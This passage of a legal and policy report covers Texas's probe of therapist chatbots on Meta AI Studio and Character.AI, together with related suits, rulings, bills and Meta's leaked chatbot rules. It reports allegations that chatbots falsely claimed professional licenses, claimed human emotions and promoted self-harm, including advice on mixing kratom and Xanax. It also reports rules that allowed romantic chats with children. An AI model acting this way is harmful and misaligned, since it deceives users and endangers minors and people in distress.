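Meta could reply that its model only processes what users put in. In Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke notes that some courts have protected algorithms that treat all content neutrally, but Walke reads Section 230 as excluding AI-generated text. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the prompting user as "co-creators", according to the magazine Reason. This fits therapist characters fairly well, because the creator supplies the role, the user asks about the license and the model supplies the license number. But co-creation may not help Meta much if being responsible "in part" is enough to lose the protection.

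A federal court in California considered a similar question on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools to help create their ads. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, the judge held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools had themselves generated the fraudulent words and images. If a scammer asked for an ad promising huge weekly returns and the tool added a slogan about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck", the slogan would be Meta's content. By that reasoning, if a user asked for a therapist and the model added a license number, the number would also be Meta's content.

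*Bouck* is far from settling the matter, because the judge assumed that the allegations were true, the case was about advertisements, and other courts need not follow it. Katten's lawyers contrast *Bouck* with rulings that protect AI tools that only help an advertisement reach more people.

Most suits over chatbots have not depended on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims about the chatbot's design proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported. The company had not raised Section 230, said Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case for the family's side.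 In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, a decision that relied on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The ruling most useful to Meta is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The judge found that, because of ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken the output in question as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors was evidence against negligence. Meta would argue that its own disclaimers have the same effect as ChatGPT's warnings, and Texas would answer that the therapist characters contradict those disclaimers.

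Two further rulings concern Meta's social networks. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* describes a decision that lets Massachusetts's case over Instagram's design go ahead. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, calls the decision misguided because it will make platforms fight long and costly suits before they can appeal. The ruling does not bind Texas courts. If they took the same approach, Meta would face more pressure to settle even if it had a good chance of winning on appeal.

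### The leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, four days before the Texas announcement, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters text.

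The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They included the line "every inch of you is a masterpiece" in an example of an acceptable reply to a shirtless eight-year-old, but they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The leaked rules also let chatbots produce false content, including false medical information, if they said it was untrue. For example, a chatbot could write an article claiming that a living British royal had chlamydia if it added a disclaimer. But the rules barred chatbots from giving definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

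Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. In early August, after Reuters asked about them, it removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version. In a fuller statement to Fox News, the company described the examples as notes from teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals listed in the document.

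The report covered romantic chat and false content. It did not show that Meta marketed its chatbots as therapy or approved of fake licenses, so it is only indirectly relevant to the Texas claims. It does show that Meta wrote detailed rules for its models' replies, which weakens the argument that the company merely passes on users' words, and that Meta considered a disclaimer enough to make some false statements acceptable. Texas could use a civil investigative demand to ask whether the rules had a similar entry on professional credentials.

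### Letters, a hearing and the Federal Trade Commission

The day after the Reuters report, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation of Meta. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he told the company to preserve its records and gave it until 19 September to produce every version of the standards, its controls for minors and the names of those who had changed the rules. Two of his demands were close to the subject of the Texas investigation: risk reviews that mentioned medical advice or self-harm, and drafts of what Meta had told the public and regulators about its limits on medical advice.

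Hawley also signed a bipartisan letter, led by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, that pressed Meta to bar targeted advertising to minors and set up a mental-health referral system, according to *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, from Schatz's office. In a letter of 8 September, Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether, as he had first asked in 2023. He asked for answers by 29 September about the standards, training on young users' data and any research into chatbots' effects on them.

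At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee that month, three parents testified about harm their children had suffered after using chatbots. Zuckerberg declined to appear. On 18 September Hawley widened the investigation beyond Meta to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and set a new deadline of 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He made these requests by letter, so they lacked the force of a civil investigative demand. No public findings from the investigation had emerged by early December 2026.

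The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. FTC (2025) lists questions relevant to the Texas investigation, including how the companies approve characters, what they tell users about the chatbots' features and how they use personal information from chats. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders are therefore not accusations, and the announcement set no date for a report.

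### The bills in Congress

Hawley's GUARD Act addresses therapist characters most directly. It would require chatbots to tell all users, before and during a conversation, that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and would ban AI companions for minors. State attorneys general could enforce it alongside the federal government, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation (25 times the DTPA maximum), according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. A state would also have much less to argue about what users believed, because failing to give the notice would itself be the violation.

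The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after an amendment limited its age checks to companion chatbots, Roll Call reported. Civil-liberties groups object that the bill's wording is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The House passed a different package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) mentions no matching rule on professional credentials. Supporters say the bill sets a minimum that states can exceed, but a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

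On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the rival Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It was one of four child-safety proposals the committee advanced that day, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Senate version would impose a duty to design products with children's safety in mind, a duty that the House left out.

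Senators have introduced several other bills. One, S. 2937, would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

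### Meta's changes to its characters

By October 2025, Meta was limiting teenagers to a select group of AI characters "for now" and training its AIs to guide them to expert resources instead of discussing certain topics, a spokesperson told Nolan. In January 2026, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters entirely while it built a new version with parental controls. Like Character.AI's restriction, the suspension depends on the company correctly identifying teenagers, and it does not protect vulnerable adults.

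On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped letting anyone create or edit characters in AI Studio. Existing characters stay active, and the company is moving them to its latest model infrastructure. This makes it harder for Meta to blame users for what a therapist character says from now on, because the character's creator can no longer correct its description and never had a chance to test the system that will generate its replies.

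## The suits Texas filed next: Meta over WhatsApp, and OpenAI

Nearly sixteen months after Texas announced its investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, no result is public. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no Texas suit against Character.AI, no settlement with it and no report of a court dispute over the civil investigative demands. Texas has sued Meta since announcing the investigation, but over WhatsApp. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) reviews the state's main actions up to late May and does not mention the August 2025 investigation.

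In August 2026, Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026) listed Character.AI among the companies Paxton had sued. This is probably a mistake, because two months later a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court that Kentucky's was the only suit by an attorney general against the company. The lack of public news doesn't show that Texas has dropped the matter, because the office must keep the documents it collects confidential.

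Two later suits give a better idea of how Texas would argue such a case. The WhatsApp suit is about a promise of privacy, and the OpenAI suit is about a chatbot.

### The WhatsApp suit

On 21 May 2026, Texas sued Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp in state court in Harrison County. WhatsApp advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Texas alleges that the companies can read "virtually all" of these communications, so it says the advertising violates the DTPA.

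The petition and the office's news release rely on whistleblowers who say that Meta has access to messages, according to The Texas Tribune. The petition also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who told the US Senate in 2018 that Facebook's systems "do not see the content" of WhatsApp messages. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department investigator reached a similar conclusion to the whistleblowers early in 2026, writing that there was "no limit" to the type of WhatsApp message Meta could view. The department closed the investigation soon afterwards, and one of Bloomberg's sources said senior leaders ordered the closure. This could mean that the leaders thought the conclusion was wrong or that they did not want to pursue it. The technical evidence for the investigator's conclusion is not public.

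Meta replied that WhatsApp "cannot access people's encrypted communications" and that it would fight the suit. Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation and a permanent injunction against reading Texans' messages without their consent.

Meta clearly promises privacy on WhatsApp, and the two sides disagree about whether it can read the messages. In the dispute over therapist characters, the companies openly keep and use the chats, so the argument is about what the promise of privacy meant and who made it. A win over WhatsApp would not help Texas much with that argument, because Meta wrote WhatsApp's advertising itself.

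The injunction would also need rewriting for chatbots. A company can't run a chatbot without processing what people type, so a court would have to restrict how the company uses the chats afterwards, such as for training or advertising.

Texas may already have asked Meta about this. The day before the WhatsApp suit, it announced an investigation of Meta's camera-equipped AI glasses, which covers a claim that a Kenyan subcontractor can see users' private information. Crowell & Moring quote the civil investigative demand, in which Texas asks whether Meta "deceptively misrepresents the extent of its use of private data". The unpublished demands of August 2025 may well contain a similar question.

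Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, object to this use of the DTPA. They argue that Texas uses the statute against any deception by a business, including old or obscure statements that no consumer relied on. Zuckerberg's remark is a good example, since it was eight years old and addressed to senators. But the state does not have to prove reliance, and the WhatsApp petition also cites marketing aimed at users. The objection is weaker for a therapist character's false claim to be licensed, because the user reads that claim in the conversation.

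In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from exploitation, at that state's maximum of $5,000 per violation. That works out at 75,000 violations, which would cost up to $750 million at the Texas maximum of $10,000 each.

### The OpenAI suit

On 23 October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes the petition at length. Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers and offered children unsuitable content without adequate age checks. It also alleges that ChatGPT:

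- "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability";
- "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety";
- "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

In a second count, under the SCOPE Act, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that OpenAI asks users of the paid version for their age without checking it. Texas also says that OpenAI does not verify parents' identities or give them the controls the Act requires.

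| | August 2025 announcement | October 2026 petition |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' marketing | May present the services as mental-health tools | Presents ChatGPT as safe and reliable |
| What the chatbot claims to be | A licensed professional | Something with human emotions |
| Who writes the chatbot's role | Often a user | OpenAI |
| Privacy | Chatbots promise confidentiality while the companies log chats and use them for advertising | Parents lack tools to limit the sharing or sale of a child's data |
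| Children | Prominent, but no allegation depends on age | A separate count under a children's law |
| Evidence cited | None | Other lawsuits, news reports and research on teenagers |

OpenAI runs its own assistant, so it cannot blame a user for writing "licensed psychologist" in a character's description. It could still argue that a user's prompts shaped a particular reply, but its Section 230 defense looks weaker than Character.AI's or Meta's.

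The allegation about emotions is harder to prove than one about a false license, because anyone can look up a license number, as the Consumer Federation of America's testers did. OpenAI would probably argue that nobody reads "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as a factual claim to have human feelings. On reliability, OpenAI can point to *Walters*, in which a Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Texas would have to show that OpenAI told users something different in its marketing.

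The petition supports its claim about safety by citing the death of a Texas teenager in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT advised that it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. It also cites two shootings, in Florida and British Columbia, by attackers who had used ChatGPT beforehand. Texas takes much of this from other people's lawsuits, so those allegations are only as strong as the lawsuits. The DTPA mostly excludes claims for injury and death, so Texas presumably includes the incidents to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were false.

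Some of the wording in the Texas petition is not original either. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) quotes a passage on age checks from that complaint. The Texas petition contains an almost identical passage. That part of the Texas case probably doesn't depend on documents the state obtained through its own investigation.

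OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Tribune's request for comment, and a news search on 6 December found no later reply or motion in the Texas case. After eight other states sued it on 14 October, OpenAI said it had built industry-leading protections for different ages, which is its nearest public answer to Texas. That is hard to reconcile with Texas's claim that the free version has no age check "whatsoever", and a court should be able to establish fairly easily which is right.

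The SCOPE Act count could significantly affect Character.AI and Meta. A platform for sharing characters fits the Act's description of a social service better than ChatGPT does. If a court decides that the Act covers ChatGPT, the character platforms will have little chance of avoiding it. If the court decides that it does not, Texas can still argue that the character platforms are different because of their sharing features.

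Texas is asking for the same penalties per violation as in the WhatsApp suit, the surrender of OpenAI's gains, legal fees and a jury trial. The injunction it wants is more ambitious and would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. It would also bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release. This second condition goes far beyond correcting a false statement, because it would give a county court a veto over new AI models in the state. The ban on minors would also invite a First Amendment defense. A similar ban would change less for Character.AI and Meta, because both have already voluntarily restricted minors' use of characters.

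### The charge of political enforcement

Both suits came at convenient moments for Paxton, who was running for the US Senate. Texas sued WhatsApp in the last days of his Republican primary runoff against Senator John Cornyn, and sued OpenAI eleven days before the general election. The Texas Tribune reported that after winning the runoff, Paxton told supporters that in Washington he would keep protecting Texas children from Big Tech.

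The choice of defendants has drawn more pointed criticism. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that OpenAI is a leading competitor of Elon Musk, who was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had been criticized for letting users make fake pornography from photos, including photos of children. California opened an investigation, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. Nathan Johnson, then the Democratic candidate for attorney general, told Axios that Paxton "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk".

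Johnson was a campaign opponent, but the omission is real. It is weaker evidence of favoritism in the August 2025 investigation. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry a month later did include Musk's company X.AI, but Texas had an ordinary reason to start with Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, because the consumer groups' complaint that June had named only those two as hosts of therapist characters.

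Critics also object to the use of private lawyers. Keller Postman, the firm bringing the WhatsApp suit, billed Texas $93.36 million for about 28,000 hours on the facial-recognition case against Meta, according to Bloomberg Government. That is more than $3,300 an hour, although the firm worked on contingency and bore much of the risk of losing. The lawyers in the OpenAI suit include Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office’s work* (2025), the political scientist Paul Nolette questioned why the state had not put such work on the open market. Paxton says his office lacks the staff to take on companies with "practically unlimited resources".

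Contingency fees also give a private firm good reason to prefer suing Meta or OpenAI over the bankrupt Character Technologies.

The office presents its technology cases as ordinary enforcement. When Paxton opened the December 2024 investigations, he said they would help ensure that companies obey laws "designed to protect children from exploitation and harm". The results give this some support. Texas has filed at least two dozen suits against large technology companies in five years and won settlements of $1.4 billion each from Meta and Google. Joanna Forster, a Crowell & Moring partner who advises such companies, told the Tribune that Paxton has "been winning".

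Other states, where Paxton's campaign is not a factor, have brought similar cases. A month before Kentucky sued Character Technologies, 42 attorneys general from both parties urged more than a dozen companies to add safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed delusions, Bloomberg Government reported. A bipartisan coalition also demanded that xAI stop Grok from generating sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Politics may well explain when Texas sued and why it has not sued Musk, but it is a poor explanation for the subject of the suits, because attorneys general of both parties have taken up the same subject.

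### The next attorney general

Paxton lost the Senate race to the Democrat James Talarico. Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, won the race for attorney general and takes office in January 2027. He will be the first Democrat in the post in almost 30 years.

Johnson can continue, widen, settle or drop the investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI. An attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue", the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus told Rahman (2026) in *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*. Johnson's statements so far suggest that he will keep pursuing technology companies. In an interview reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), he named consumer protection among his most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected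 it. Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen contentious cases since the election, but the ones named in the interview are against nonprofits and out-of-state doctors.

Johnson also told Axios that he would not be selective in enforcing the law, which would make it awkward to pursue Meta and OpenAI while ignoring Grok. He plans to send the legislature recommendations within 30 days of taking office for updating consumer-protection, competition and employment law to deal with AI. A ban on chatbots claiming professional licenses would fill a gap in the state's 2026 AI law, though Johnson has not publicly committed to one.

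His first deadline comes from the Character Technologies bankruptcy, where any claim by Texas is due roughly three months after he takes over.
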